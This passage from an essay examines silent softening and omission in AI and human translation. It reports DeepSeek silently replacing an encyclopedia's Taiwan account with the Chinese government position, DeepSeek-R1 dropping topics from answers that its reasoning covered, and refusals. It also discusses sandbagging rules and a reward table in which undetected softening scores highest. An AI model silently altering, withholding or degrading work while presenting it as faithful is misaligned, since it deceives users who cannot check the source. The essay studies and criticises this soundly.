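| A model gave a summary in "neutral" language instead of the text | Only if it called the result a summary |
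| GPT-5 offered to repeat a text "with the graphic parts redacted" | Yes, before any text was cut |
| A model agreed to repeat the full text, stopped partway, and explained why or asked whether to go on | Yes, but only at the point where it stopped |
| A model pointed the user to authoritative sources instead | Yes |

The Taiwan case is a serious silent substitution, because the user asked for an encyclopedia's account and received the Chinese government's position instead. In February 2025, DeepSeek had refused to repeat the Taiwan text in English, Chinese, Spanish and French, though not in Russian. The substitution dates from April. On this subject, the substitution was worse than the earlier refusals, but counting only refusals would have made the change look like an improvement.

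GPT-5's offer of a redacted version is closer to the furniture shop example's softened translation with a note, because the user knows roughly what will be missing and can decline the offer.

The researchers nevertheless write of all these approaches that "at their core, these strategies are deceptive", because they let a model appear cooperative while it follows its own constraints. That seems too broad. Deception normally involves giving someone a false belief, and offering a redacted text doesn't do that. A librarian who says "I can't lend you that book, but I can tell you what's in it" may be unhelpful but isn't deceptive. Responses written under OpenAI's safe-completion policy, which favours a limited answer over a flat refusal, aren't deceptive either, as long as they make the limits clear.

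The charge fits the Taiwan substitution well. It also partly fits the texts that stop halfway, since they omit part of what was promised. But the user can see that the text has stopped and ask for the rest.

A better argument for the researchers' view is that a model's reply can disclose a change and still mislead the user about the reason for it or about the original text. A user who reads in GPT-4.1's reply that a page is too long may waste time shortening it when the real obstacle is the subject. GPT-5 offered a "neutral overview" in place of the page on the Weinstein effect, implying that the original wasn't neutral without explaining what was wrong with it.

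### Filters around translation services

Some silent omissions come from automatic censorship rules rather than a language model's decision. In *Lost in Translation*, Ruo, Knockel and Reichert (2024) of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab tested five online translation services available in China, four from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Youdao, and the fifth Microsoft's Bing. They found more than 10,000 such rules across the five. When a text triggered a rule, the service typically removed the line or sentence containing the trigger or returned nothing, and only Alibaba told the user.

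Lantern, which makes software for bypassing internet censorship, publishes an automated summary of the paper with more detail on each service. It gives the total as 11,634 rules and Alibaba's notice as "Query csi check not pass". The notice is not a clear explanation, but a user who sees it knows that the translation has failed.

Users can also tell from a blank result that something went wrong, even without a notice, though they may blame the connection. A missing line is much harder to notice, as in the cut version of the furniture complaint, so a service that removes less text can mislead its users more.

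According to Lantern, Tencent removed the entire output for 15 ways of writing the name of Xi Jinping, China's leader, including spellings in Latin letters and a version with the characters in the wrong order. A rule of this kind matches a string of characters, whatever the rest of the sentence means. It should remove sentences that praise Xi as well as sentences that attack him, so the result is omission based on subject rather than softening or flattening.

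The rules also cover very different material from the slurs and swearing in the paraphrase and translation experiments. Of 286 rules the researchers sampled at random, only one concerned erotic content. Most targeted dissidents, Communist Party leaders, the Tiananmen Square protests, the banned religious movement Falun Gong or criticism of the government.

The direction of translation can matter too. Most of the rules are in Chinese, and Alibaba and Bing check only the text the user enters. They may therefore omit a Chinese sentence about Tiananmen Square when translating it into English, but translate the English version of the same sentence into Chinese. Baidu and Tencent apply the same rules to the input and the output, so the Chinese wording can trigger them in either direction. Youdao also checks both, but with different rules for each. A test that only translated into Chinese would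 make Alibaba and Bing look more faithful than they are.

This also makes it hard to rank the services. Chiu (2024), in *Microsoft Bing’s censorship in China is even “more extreme” than Chinese companies’*, reported that Bing's translation and search services in China censor more than their Chinese competitors do. But Lantern's summary suggests that Bing removes less than Baidu, Tencent or Youdao when translating into Chinese.

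An earlier report, the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI champion iFlytek censors politically sensitive terms on its translation app*, described similar filtering in an app that translated the English phrase "Taiwan independence" into Mandarin as just "Taiwan". When the reporters typed the Mandarin phrase instead, they received an asterisk. Unlike the asterisk, "Taiwan" gives readers no sign that anything is missing. Baidu's app had no such restrictions when the newspaper checked, but Ruo and colleagues later found censorship in five services, including Baidu's. *Where Have All the Paragraphs Gone?* (Streisand, Wustrow and Houmansadr, 2023) points out that publishers in China also often cut translated books without telling readers or authors.

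In all these services, the filter is a layer around the translator. It can delete a sentence but can't reword one, so it would never turn "your driver lied" into "a miscommunication". Youdao's rules include long nonsensical sequences that a person is unlikely to have written, which suggests that it also uses a trained classifier, but such a classifier would still only block text, not reword it. The study is therefore strong evidence that widely used translation services silently omit political content, but it doesn't show what a language model does when it translates the same content without a filter.

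### Filters around chatbots

A chatbot can have both layers, and one way to tell them apart is to look at what the service sends to the user's device. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, 2026) used this approach to study DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen, Doubao and Baidu Chat. Slides from Censored Planet, the laboratory that did the work, describe 80 queries in three languages for each service, or 1,200 samples.

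The researchers found filters that checked the user's input, the web search results and the finished answer. Some services sent a nearly complete answer to the user's device before blocking it. In those cases, the language model had written about the forbidden subject, and another part of the service stopped the user from reading it.

This kind of evidence would help interpret the AI Watchman results. If DeepSeek had begun to send the Wikipedia page on the Uyghurs before the error message appeared, the refusal would clearly have come from a filter. The Taiwan substitution is harder to explain this way, because a filter that only blocks text can't produce a new passage.

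### Comparing a model's reasoning with its answer

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for omissions by the model itself in DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. If a subject appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, the model can't have left it out through ignorance.

They collected 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives material censored in China. Each topic was linked to at least one article that the authorities had suppressed. In February and March 2025, they asked the model in Mandarin to comment on each topic as a social issue in China. They also used 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the Maui wildfires and global warming.

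For 12 of the 646 topics (1.9%), the model gave neither reasoning nor an answer. Four of these requests produced the "Content Exists Risk" error and eight produced an empty reply. For the rest, the researchers calculated a relevance score:

relevance score = topic words in the answer ÷ topic words in the reasoning × 100

Suppose the topic is "Shanghai lockdown food shortages" and all four words appear in the reasoning. If the answer mentions only Shanghai and food, the score is 50, and if it mentions none of the four words, the score is 0. The researchers counted a score of 0 as censorship and found it for 72 topics, about 11%. Zero scores were more common for specific events than for general themes, and most common for topics about the legal system, politics and history. No topics about technology or the environment scored 0.

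The score is fairly crude. An answer could discuss a topic in other words and still get 0, while one that names the topic but avoids everything controversial about it could get 100. None of the 20 comparison topics scored 0, which is reassuring, but 20 is too few to settle much. Even if the model dropped ordinary topics at the same 11% rate, there would be about a one in ten chance that none of the 20 scored 0. The differences between subjects are more convincing, since carelessness or rewording wouldn't obviously affect court cases more than technology.

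In a second test, the researchers gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 is based on, and had it write an answer. They then listed the words that appeared in V3's answer but not in R1's. They concluded that R1 suppressed references to transparency, government accountability and civic mobilisation, and occasionally amplified language that matched state propaganda. Two models can word an answer differently for many reasons, so a single missing word is weak evidence of suppression. The test could also miss omissions, because V3 comes from the same company and may avoid the same things.

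In their study of political figures, Noels and colleagues called refusals "hard" censorship to distinguish them from soft censorship. Their measure of soft censorship can detect subtler omissions than the relevance score can. For example, if most models mention a politician's fraud conviction and one describes only his career, that model has left something out, even though it names him in every sentence. But the measure can't detect the omission if every model leaves out the conviction.

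Both studies tested answers to open requests. There was no source text, so an evasive answer could be poor but not unfaithful, and the results are only indirect evidence of how models edit, translate or summarize. A model that avoids a subject in its own comments might still accurately translate someone else's article about it.

Comparing a model's reasoning with its answer would work well for translation, though. If the reasoning on the furniture complaint included the customer calling the driver a liar, but the translation referred only to a miscommunication, the comparison would rule out the most innocent explanation, that the model misread the Spanish. It wouldn't show why the model made the change.

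Open requests do not necessarily bring out more censorship than transformation tasks do. DeepSeek-R1 openly refused to comment on only 1.9% of the censored topics, while the DeepSeek model in AI Watchman refused to repeat about 31% of the pages on Chinese sensitive topics. The two figures come from different models and different lists of topics, and a long Wikipedia page contains many more words that could trigger a filter than a short question does. The task itself may also matter, because a model can comment on a sensitive subject in harmless words, but to repeat a page it has to reproduce whatever the page contains. Giving the same model the same topics both as questions and as texts to repeat would show how much of the gap comes from the task.

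## What professional codes and AI developers' rules require

Like the furniture shop manager with his chatbot, a judge who relies on a court interpreter can't check the translation. Interpreters, translators and editors have spent decades writing rules for this situation. The rules don't bind software companies, and professionals don't always follow them, as the softened Netflix subtitles suggest. But they are a good guide to what a client can reasonably expect from someone who offers a faithful translation or a light edit.

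### Interpreting in court

American courts have some of the strictest rules. In 1995, the National Center for State Courts published a model code for court interpreters, and almost every state has since adopted it to some degree, according to *A history of the code of ethics for judiciary interpreters* (2024), from the National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators. The central rule, according to Hewitt's *Model Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in the Judiciary*, is that interpreters must translate "without altering, omitting, or adding anything", and without explanation.

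The commentary extends this to statements that are obscene, rambling or incoherent, or that don't answer the question. Interpreters should also keep the speaker's register and convey emotional emphasis without mimicking it. If a witness shouts that the driver is a damn liar, the interpreter should use an equally strong phrase and a tone that conveys the anger, but shouldn't copy gestures such as banging the table.

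Hewitt's reasons for this are that the court needs an English version that reflects precisely what the witness said, and that a person who speaks no English should be in the same position as everyone else in the room. Equal treatment rules out changes meant to help the witness as well as changes meant to harm them. When an English-speaking witness swears, it affects the jury's impression of them, so an interpreter who removes a foreign witness's swearing gives that witness an advantage.

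Interpreters must keep a speaker's uncertainty too. The *Code of Ethics* of the Texas Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators (TAJIT), which binds the association's members and closely resembles NAJIT's code, requires them to convey every hedge, false start and repetition. They can't turn "He, I think he lied to me" into "He lied to me". The Texas code also requires them to preserve register. HaloGuard's builders got clean, formal prose from leading models by default, which would break that rule even if every swear word were kept.

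A rule in NAJIT's *Some Thoughts on Impartiality and Neutrality* also requires court interpreters to stay neutral and refrain from commenting on the case. Korp Edwards (2012) explains in *Time for a Paradigm Shift, Part III* that interpreters shouldn't filter the proceedings through their own views, because someone who speaks English hears the proceedings without a third party's interference.

These rules came partly from distrust of interpreters. Janis Palma, the retired court interpreter who wrote NAJIT's history, describes American courts in which witnesses interpreted for other witnesses, and co-defendants for defendants. A professor who studied state courts in the late 1970s found no quality standards for interpreters. Palma sees the 1995 code as guardrails that institutions put up against untrained interpreters, and she thinks today's much better trained interpreters should write their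 own. She may be right about interpreters, but a code for people whose competence the court can't take for granted suits language models quite well.

### Interpreting and translating elsewhere

The Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators (AUSIT) has the plainest rule on softening. Under its *Code of Ethics and Code of Conduct* (2012), interpreters and translators "do not soften, strengthen or alter the messages being conveyed". Candidates for Australia's national certification must know the code, which is still current, although AUSIT began reviewing it in August 2025.

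Interpreters must convey even obvious untruths as the speaker presented them, because they are responsible for conveying the message completely and accurately, while the speaker is responsible for its content. On that view, concerns about defamation did not justify GPT-5's refusal to repeat the Wikipedia page on the Weinstein effect.

Health-care interpreters have similar guidance. NCIHC's *Supplements*, which expand on the field's standards of practice, state that interpreters don't omit or distort a message because it offends them or makes them uncomfortable. Medical grounds alone easily justify this, because a patient's sudden rudeness can be a symptom.

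Written translation allows a little more room. AUSIT expects translators to find out what the translation is for before they start, and to deliver one that is complete and impartial and also suits that purpose. If they notice discriminatory language, a factual mistake or wording that would defeat the purpose of the text abroad, they should bring it to the client's attention. Suppose a hotel wants its brochure in Japanese, and the English text contains a joke about foreigners. The translator warns the hotel, which can cut the joke or keep it. The translator doesn't quietly drop it. (The duty to warn doesn't apply when the client needs a certified, exact reproduction.)

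The American Translators Association has loosened its wording over time. Its members once promised to convey meaning "faithfully, accurately, and impartially". The association's *Code of Ethics and Professional Practice Commentary* (2020) explained that a translation should have the same emotional impact as the original and that it would be inappropriate to "clean up" objectionable language. It also advised that translators should not, in most cases, impose American gender-neutral language on a language that is patriarchal by nature. Where a term has no good equivalent, a footnote or a note to the client may be the best solution.

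The present code, the American Translators Association's *Code of Ethics and Professional Responsibility* (2022), asks members to convey meaning "accurately, appropriately, and without bias", depending on the source, purpose, audience and medium. It adds the word "appropriately" and drops "faithfully", which was in the earlier code. A translator could cite the new wording to defend milder film subtitles for a family audience. It would be much harder to cite it to defend a milder translation of a complaint letter, because there is no good reason to hide an accusation from the shop manager who receives it. The preamble gives another reason to read "appropriately" narrowly, since it notes that translators have "a great deal of power" because the people on either side of them couldn't otherwise communicate.

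The International Federation of Translators (FIT) approved the oldest of these documents, *La Charte du traducteur*, in 1963 and amended it in 1994. The charter requires every translation to be faithful and to "render exactly the idea and form of the original", and describes this as both a moral and a legal obligation. The next article adds that faithful doesn't mean literal, and that translators may adapt a text so that readers in another country can feel its form, atmosphere and deeper meaning. This permission covers replacing a Spanish swear word with an English one of the same strength to keep an effect that a literal version would lose, but it doesn't cover removing the word because it is rude.

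### Turning the work down

Translators can still decline a job. Under AUSIT's code, members who would find it hard to remain impartial, because of personal beliefs or anything else, turn down the assignment or offer to withdraw. Once they have accepted a job, they complete it unless ethical reasons prevent them.

Court interpreters report any personal bias to the presiding officer. Hewitt's example is an interpreter who has survived a sexual assault and may wish to be excused from a case about a similar crime. Nobody would blame her for asking, but if she stayed and quietly left out the worst details of the testimony, the court would have an incomplete record and would not know it needed another interpreter.

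Codes differ on when translators must refuse. A 1988 code of the American Translators Association told members to turn down work they believed was for illegal or dishonest purposes, or against the public interest. TAJIT members must decline work if the conditions make accuracy impossible. FIT's charter is harder to interpret. It requires translators to refuse to give a text "an interpretation" they don't approve of, which seems to refer to how they translate the text rather than whether they agree with it. This might require a translator to refuse a client's order to make a harsh letter sound friendly.

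The codes also separate a professional's own comments from the client's words. Court interpreters may interrupt to ask for a repetition or to correct their own mistake, but Hewitt tells them to make clear that they are speaking for themselves. AUSIT interpreters with a second role, such as helping patients find their way around a hospital, don't switch between roles "without notice". A silently softened translation breaks this rule because it presents wording the model judged acceptable as the customer's own.

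### Edits that the author or reader can see

Unlike interpreters, copy-editors are paid to change the text, so what matters is who approves the changes. In book publishing, a copy-editor usually marks corrections as tracked changes and writes a query in the margin wherever a change might affect the meaning. The author then accepts or rejects each change. The Chartered Institute of Editing and Proofreading, Britain's professional body for editors, has a code of practice for such work. When a chatbot returns an edited essay without marking its changes, the author has to compare the two versions to review them.

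Translators have claimed the same protection for their own texts. Under FIT's charter, publishers may not change a translation without the translator's prior consent. AUSIT requires a reviser to return the translation to the translator for approval. If somebody changes it later without the translator's knowledge, the translator is no longer responsible for it.

The Canadian Association of Journalists' *Ethics Guidelines* (2023) commit journalists to keeping quotations in context, trying to convey the original tone, and not changing the meaning of a statement when they edit it. These rules are close to what a faithful summary requires, since a journalist can cut nine tenths of an interview and still convey how angry the speaker was.

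In quotations, three dots show where the writer has cut something, square brackets enclose anything the writer has added, and "[sic]" marks an error that was in the original. Style guides allow a few silent changes. For example, *The Chicago Manual of Style*, which many American publishers use, lets writers capitalize the first letter of a quotation or correct an obvious typing error in a modern source. Readers who know the convention know roughly what may have been changed.

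Scholarly editors apply the same idea to whole books. An editor of a nineteenth-century novel may have to choose between a manuscript and several printed versions, each with different mistakes. Each correction is called an emendation, and a full critical edition lists them so that readers can reconstruct the source text. To keep the list manageable, the editor may say in the introduction that certain kinds of change, such as turning "&" into "and", are not listed. Editors call this silent emendation.

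An announcement of this kind works because the change is mechanical. If an editor has replaced every "&" with "and", a reader who meets "and" knows that the author may have written "&", and that nothing else about the word is in doubt. An announcement such as "I have moderated the language where it seemed excessive" would leave the reader guessing about every sentence in the book. The same objection applies to a notice in a chatbot's terms of service that it may adjust offensive content. The notice wouldn't help the furniture shop manager work out that the driver had been called a liar.

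### The quarrel over historical documents

Editors have disagreed about how much they may change without noting it. In *The Editing of Historical Documents* (1978), the American textual scholar G. Thomas Tanselle criticised large editions of American statesmen's papers, whose editors had often regularised punctuation and capitalisation and expanded abbreviations without recording each change. Thomas Jefferson, for example, usually began his sentences with a small letter, and the editors of his papers supplied capitals.

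Tanselle objected that the spelling and punctuation of a private letter are part of the evidence. They can show haste, education or mood, and an editor can't know which details a later historian will need. Crossed-out words matter for the same reason. If a politician replaced "furious" with "disappointed", an edition that prints only "disappointed" hides the fact that the writer softened the word. He also objected to partial modernisation, because the result was neither what the writer had written nor consistently modern.

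Historical editors replied that most people read these volumes for what Jefferson thought, and that a page full of editorial symbols would put many of them off. Recording every comma takes time and money, and some of these projects were already going to take decades. Anyone who needed the original punctuation could consult the manuscript or a photograph of it.

The reply is reasonable for capital letters, but it becomes weaker as the changes become more significant, and it depends on the reader being able to check the original. A historian who suspects a misprint can go to the archive, but the shop manager can't check the customer's letter even though he has it, because he doesn't read Spanish. Even the editors Tanselle criticised most weren't trying to make their subjects sound nicer. They changed how Jefferson's sentences looked on the page, and nobody in this debate defended changing how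 angry he sounded.

### When the purpose justifies a change

Hans Vermeer and Katharina Reiss, who developed skopos theory in Germany from the late 1970s, held that the purpose of a translation determines how closely it should follow the source. "Skopos" is Greek for "aim". They saw the translator as an expert who produces a text that has to work for particular readers, rather than as an imperfect copying device.

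The furniture complaint shows why this approach is attractive. If the shop only wants to count how many customers are asking for refunds, one line in English is enough, and the swearing is irrelevant. If the driver is facing dismissal and his lawyer needs to know exactly what the customer alleged, the translation should keep every word of the accusation and probably include a note on how strong the Spanish insult is. Using the same translation of the letter for both would serve at least one of these clients badly. The codes now reflect much of this approach, as the AUSIT rule about purpose and the current American wording show.

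A translation can serve its purpose perfectly even when the purpose is bad. A government might, for example, want a foreign critic's article translated so that it sounds like praise. Christiane Nord, another German theorist, addressed this problem by adding a principle she called loyalty. The translator owes loyalty to people, namely the author, the client and the readers, whereas fidelity is a relation between two texts. A translation shouldn't contradict what the author was trying to do or be something other than what readers think they are getting. If the translator has to depart from what these people expect, the translator should tell them.

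Nord's principle belongs to the translation theory most open to adaptation. Under it, a translator could turn the complaint into a polite summary for the staff newsletter, provided the manager ordered one and it was labeled as a summary. But even this principle doesn't support silently softening the letter, because the manager never asked for a gentler version, the customer would object to losing her accusation, and the reader takes the result for a plain translation.

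The theory is hard for chatbots to apply because users rarely explain what a translation is for. A human translator would ask, but a chatbot usually gets a pasted letter with the words "translate this" and starts. In that situation, a faithful translation is the better default because it shows the user the original's tone, and they can easily ask for a milder version if they want one. A user who is given the milder version first doesn't know that it was softened, so they have no reason to ask for a faithful one.

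A more basic objection is that nobody can be as neutral as the codes demand. In *How ethical are codes of ethics*, Lambert argues that a translator's choices have a moral component and that translations reflect the translator's own worldview. *Translation Rules Are Ethical Decisions* describes an old tension between loyalty to the source and loyalty to the receiving culture, and separates it from codes of ethics, which mostly regulate a translator's relations with clients and colleagues. The professions know about these problems, and *Rewriting the AUSIT Code of Ethics* reports that when AUSIT rewrote its code, members extensively debated how much autonomy a practitioner should have.

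Lambert is surely right that every translation involves judgement. Two honest translators may disagree about whether a given Spanish insult is closer to "damn" or to something worse, but they are disagreeing about how to match the force of the original. That doesn't entitle a translator who knows how strong the word is to choose a weaker one without saying so. If anything, the need for judgement is a reason to disclose the larger decisions.

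### Where the codes agree

Under the rules for interpreters and translators, professionals shouldn't change the force of a message on their own initiative, even when it is offensive, and anyone who can't do the job properly should withdraw openly. The rules differ mainly on what a professional may do as long as they disclose it.

Disclosure often makes an editor's change acceptable, because an author can reject a tracked change and the reader of a critical edition can look up the original wording. A court interpreter who announced "I have toned that down" would still have broken the rule, and the court would want the sentence interpreted again. Notes are also less welcome in court, where interpreters need permission to explain anything, than in written translation, where the client may depend on them.

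A chatbot can switch between these roles within five minutes. The stricter standard fits when someone needs to know what another person said, and the editor's standard fits when writers are polishing their own text. No code permits substantial softening that the client didn't request and isn't told about.

### What AI developers have published

OpenAI sets out its rules for its models in the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. According to thezvi's summary of the February 2025 version, a model may transform "restricted" material, such as dangerous information and sensitive personal data, but shouldn't produce it from scratch. A model may neither produce nor transform "prohibited" content, which covers only sexual material involving minors.

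The distinction makes sense because a user who pastes in a page already has it, so translating it usually gives away less than writing a new text on the same subject would. A translation gives away more if the user couldn't read the original. The rule is quite close to AUSIT's view that translators don't answer for what their clients write. But it only allows a model to translate a text and doesn't require the translation to be faithful, so a model that turned every insult in a user's letter into a pleasantry would still comply.

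Anthropic's equivalent, a long document it calls a constitution, comes closer to addressing silent alteration. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by thezvi, quotes a passage on what Claude should do when it decides to help with all or part of a task. Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response", which means deliberately doing worse work than it could while implying that this is its best. Claude may keep its reasons to itself if that seems prudent, but it has to be open about not helping. Anthropic calls this being a "transparent conscientious objector".

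For the complaint letter, the rule leads to nearly the same results as the professional codes. Claude could refuse to translate the letter, or soften it and add a note saying so, but it couldn't knowingly soften the letter and present the result as a translation. Claude has to disclose less about its reasons than a court interpreter, who must report a personal bias.

However, the passage covers only work that is worse on purpose. If training has given a model a habit of choosing mild words, it may be doing its best, in whatever sense a model can, and still return a softened letter. AUSIT's code does cover this case, because it forbids the alteration whatever the cause and requires translators to correct their mistakes promptly once they learn of them. Without a rule about accuracy, a rule about concealment will miss a large share of the cases.

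Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) notes that it doesn't fully apply to some of the company's models for specialised uses. Models also may not always follow a developer's published rules, since AlShikh found silent changes in recent Claude models' business writing.

### Safe completions

OpenAI's other relevant document, the August 2025 paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describes a change in safety training that the company introduced with GPT-5. Earlier training had taught models to either answer or refuse a request, largely by guessing what the user intended. This works badly when a question has both innocent and dangerous uses, as many questions about chemistry or computer security do. The new method focuses on the answer instead of the user's intent. A model should give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules, which may be a full answer, a general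 one without the dangerous details, or a refusal that points to something safer.

During training, each answer gets a score for helpfulness, *h*, and one for safety, *s*, and the reward is their product:

reward = h × s

Because the helpfulness and safety scores are multiplied, an answer has to do reasonably well on both, and a zero on either one makes the total zero.

The paper is mainly about questions, so it would be unfair to read it as advice on translation. Still, the invented scores below illustrate what could go wrong if a developer applied the formula to a translation of something nasty.

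| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful translation | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Refusal | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Silent softening, if the grader doesn't notice | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Silent softening, if the grader checks the source | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Silent softening is the worst of the four choices if the grader who assigns the helpfulness score compares the translation with the source and treats a hidden change as a serious failure, but it is the best if the grader checks only whether the output is fluent and on topic. The product itself does not reward a model for disclosing what it left out.

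When OpenAI released GPT-5, it said that it had trained the model to tell users transparently why it was refusing. That helps when the model refuses a request completely, but limited answers are harder to handle. A general answer to a general question leaves the user with less information, but a translation limited in the same way, with no note, also misleads them about what somebody wrote.

Put next to the professional codes, the developers' rules look like this:

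| Who | May they soften a text on their own initiative? | What if they object to it? | What do they have to disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American court interpreters | No, even if it is obscene | Report the bias; they may ask to be excused | Bias, and corrections of their own errors |
| AUSIT translators | No | Decline the job or offer to withdraw | Discriminatory language and other problems in the source |
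| Scholarly editors | Not silently | Add a note | Each emendation, or the class it belongs to |
| Claude, under Anthropic's constitution | Not if it passes off deliberately reduced work as its best | Decline all or part | That it isn't fully helping, though not why |
| OpenAI's models | The rules on supplied text settle what they may transform, not how faithfully | Give a safer answer or refuse | The reason for a refusal |

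### One hateful leaflet

Suppose leaflets in Hungarian appear in the letterboxes of a block of flats in Birmingham. They call a Roma family on the third floor vermin and urge the neighbours to smash the family's windows on Saturday night. A tenant who can't read Hungarian photographs one and asks a chatbot to translate it. Assume the model tends to avoid producing such text because of its training.

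If the model declines openly, the tenant learns that something is wrong with the leaflet and can take it to a Hungarian speaker. That takes time, and the family may not have much. A refusal that includes the reason is far better than a stock phrase. The refusal "I won't translate this because it calls for violence against a family in your building" contains most of what the tenant needs to know. Anthropic's rule would allow the model to withhold that reason, which would be a serious mistake in this case.

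If the AI translates the leaflet and adds a note, the tenant can warn the family and call the police, who will want the exact wording. AUSIT tells its members not to give opinions during an assignment, and a paragraph on the evils of racism would tell the tenant nothing. A note is useful if it tells the tenant that a Hungarian word is a slur with no English equivalent, or that the translation leaves something out. A faithful translation does carry a risk, because a sympathiser could easily delete the note and print an English edition.

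If the model softens the text silently, the tenant might read that the family "is not welcome here" and that neighbours should "make their feelings known on Saturday", which sounds like an unpleasant dispute about noise. He throws the leaflet away, and the family gets no warning before someone breaks their windows. The softening also helps the person who wrote the leaflet by making him seem much less dangerous than he is.

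One argument for silent softening is that a sympathiser who is openly refused will know to try another chatbot, while one who gets a bland translation might be satisfied with it and circulate a weaker leaflet. For some requests, that would be a good outcome.

The people most likely to believe a softened translation of the leaflet are those who can't read the original, such as the tenant, the landlord or a police officer. Someone who wants to spread the leaflet has probably read it, or knows someone who has, so he will notice that the threat is missing. A milder version could also win over neighbours whom the real one would have disgusted. The model can't soften text only for bad people, because it rarely knows who is asking. Once users learn that a translator secretly softens text, the officer has to doubt every mild translation he reads, because the Hungarian may not have been harmless.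 An open refusal would leave him in doubt about only one leaflet.

This is also why the comparison with conscientious objection only works for open refusal. Openly refusing a job lets someone else do it, while accepting it and secretly doing it badly prevents anyone from doing it properly.

The case is harder if the leaflet has a recipe for petrol bombs on the back. The model then has good reason not to translate everything, even for a tenant who means well. It could translate the rest in full and mark the omission as scholarly editors do, with a note such as "[instructions for making a weapon omitted]" where the recipe was. The tenant would know about the threat, the date and the existence of the recipe, but the translation would not help anyone make the bomb.

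## What human translators and editors do in practice

Professional codes forbid silent softening, but many professionals do it anyway, and how often they do it matters for judging AI. A chatbot that tones down a third of the swearing in a film does worse than a subtitler who keeps nearly all of it but better than one who cuts half. Few of the AI studies include human work, but researchers have been checking human translations against their sources for decades.

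### Subtitles and video games

*A descriptive study on sex-related language in the subtitling of Succession* covers all 39 episodes of the American series. The researchers listed 792 sex-related phrases and compared each with the professional subtitles shown in Spain. The phrase counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| What the subtitlers did | Share | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
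| Kept the strength | 77.90% | 617 |
| Toned the phrase down | 10.85% | 86 |
| Made it stronger | 4.41% | 35 |
| Replaced it with something inoffensive | 3.91% | 31 |
| Left it out | 2.90% | 23 |

Translators made 140 phrases (17.7%) milder, four times as many as they made stronger. In one scene, a character tells another that he just wants to give someone a blowjob. The Spanish subtitle reads "Are you speaking from experience?", which keeps the sneering tone but removes the sexual reference.

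The percentages are given to two decimal places but are less exact than that. The researchers say they excluded plain swearing, yet several of their examples are just "Fuck you". They also label the translation of "Fuck City" as equally strong and then discuss it as toned down. A few cases like these wouldn't change the overall pattern.

One reason for softening is lack of space. Viewers have to read a subtitle while the actor is speaking, so subtitlers often cut the text by 30–40%. The line "He's fucking a 20-year-old and he's planning for babies in jars" became "He wants to have kids with a 20-year-old". Shortening is a good explanation for this change because the subtitle omits the inoffensive detail about jars as well as the explicit reference to sex.

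Local taste also affects how much subtitlers soften language. Audiences in Spain are used to explicit language, while subtitles for Latin America more often tone it down. Even in Spain, a companion study of *Succession* found that subtitlers avoided direct insults to God or Jesus and used other kinds of swearing instead. Alsharhan found much more softening in Netflix's Arabic subtitles.

Subtitles can also vary by distributor. An older study of Pedro Almodóvar's film *The Flower of My Secret* found that the English subtitles on Britain's Channel 4 were bolder than those on the video cassette. The languages were the same, so the difference probably came from the companies' policies or the individual translators. It's hard to tell which, because researchers rarely interview the subtitlers in studies like these. The *Succession* researchers name the three subtitlers but didn't interview them,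 so their explanations are inferences from the subtitles.

Video game translators soften vulgar language selectively. *Translating vulgar language in video game localization* (Zhao, Chersoni and colleagues, 2025) compared the Chinese subtitles of *Black Myth: Wukong* with the official English ones. The English was less offensive overall, but an average for the whole game doesn't show where the translators softened. They tended to soften, drop or merely imply vulgar language about religion, gender and social morals, but mostly kept or strengthened it where it made exchanges between characters livelier.

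*Can LLMs Help Sun Wukong in his Journey to the West?* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper on the same game, found language models about as accurate and fluent as human translators, but criticised them for translating offensive language too literally. ChatGPT received much the same criticism for keeping the swearing in Indonesian subtitles. In both cases the model softened the language less than the professionals did, which may or may not be a fault.

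### What viewers in Malta preferred

Softening might serve viewers if they prefer it. Spiteri Miggiani and Cutajar (2026), in *Taboo and sensitive language in inclusive subtitles*, tested this in Malta with clips from American Netflix shows. Respondents compared pairs of subtitles that weakened the taboo language, matched its strength, left it out or made it stronger.

Viewers in one survey clearly preferred milder versions of swear words, whatever the kind of taboo or the story around it, although earlier research had led the researchers to expect that they would accept vulgar language. For blasphemy, they preferred complete omission. They also leaned toward less insulting versions of language about race, sexual orientation and mental health, but less strongly, and their answers varied more when the survey asked them to reflect.

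These results are a good reason for a Maltese broadcaster to choose milder subtitles, but a much weaker reason for a chatbot to soften a letter, since people may want different things from a television show and a translation they have to act on. The softening is also harder for some viewers to detect. The subtitles in the study are meant for deaf viewers as well as people who don't know the language. A hearing viewer who understands English can notice that the actor said something ruder, but a deaf viewer has only the subtitle.

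### Interpreters in court

In the early 1980s, the linguist Susan Berk-Seligson recorded 18 interpreters during 114 hours of American court proceedings. Hale reviews this work and her own recordings from Australia in *Themes and methodological issues in Court Interpreting research*.

Berk-Seligson analysed the testimony of 27 witnesses and found that their interpreters tended to add hedges, hesitations and polite forms of address. When one defendant said in Spanish, "It's a small house," the interpreter said, "Well, it's a small house." In an example from the Open University, "No" becomes "No, sir".

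Such small additions can affect a verdict. When Berk-Seligson played different versions of the same testimony to mock jurors, they found the witness more convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy if the interpreter kept the polite words instead of dropping them. Hedges had the opposite effect on most jurors.

Interpreters also weakened the lawyers' questions. In one case, a lawyer said, "You made a report about this incident, did you not?" The interpreter asked in Spanish, "Did you make a report about this incident?" This turned a question that pressed the witness to agree into a simple request for information.

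Berk-Seligson later examined one interpreter's renditions of 504 leading questions and found that half were weaker or stronger than the original. In Hale's study of 13 interpreters and 1,957 questions, the interpreters omitted tags such as "did you not?" 52.12% of the time. But she argues that omitting the tag is sometimes the most accurate choice. When an English tag is sarcastic, a Spanish tag would turn it into a sincere question, so starting the question with "So" works better. Counting missing words therefore overstates the loss of force in both human interpreting and AI translation.

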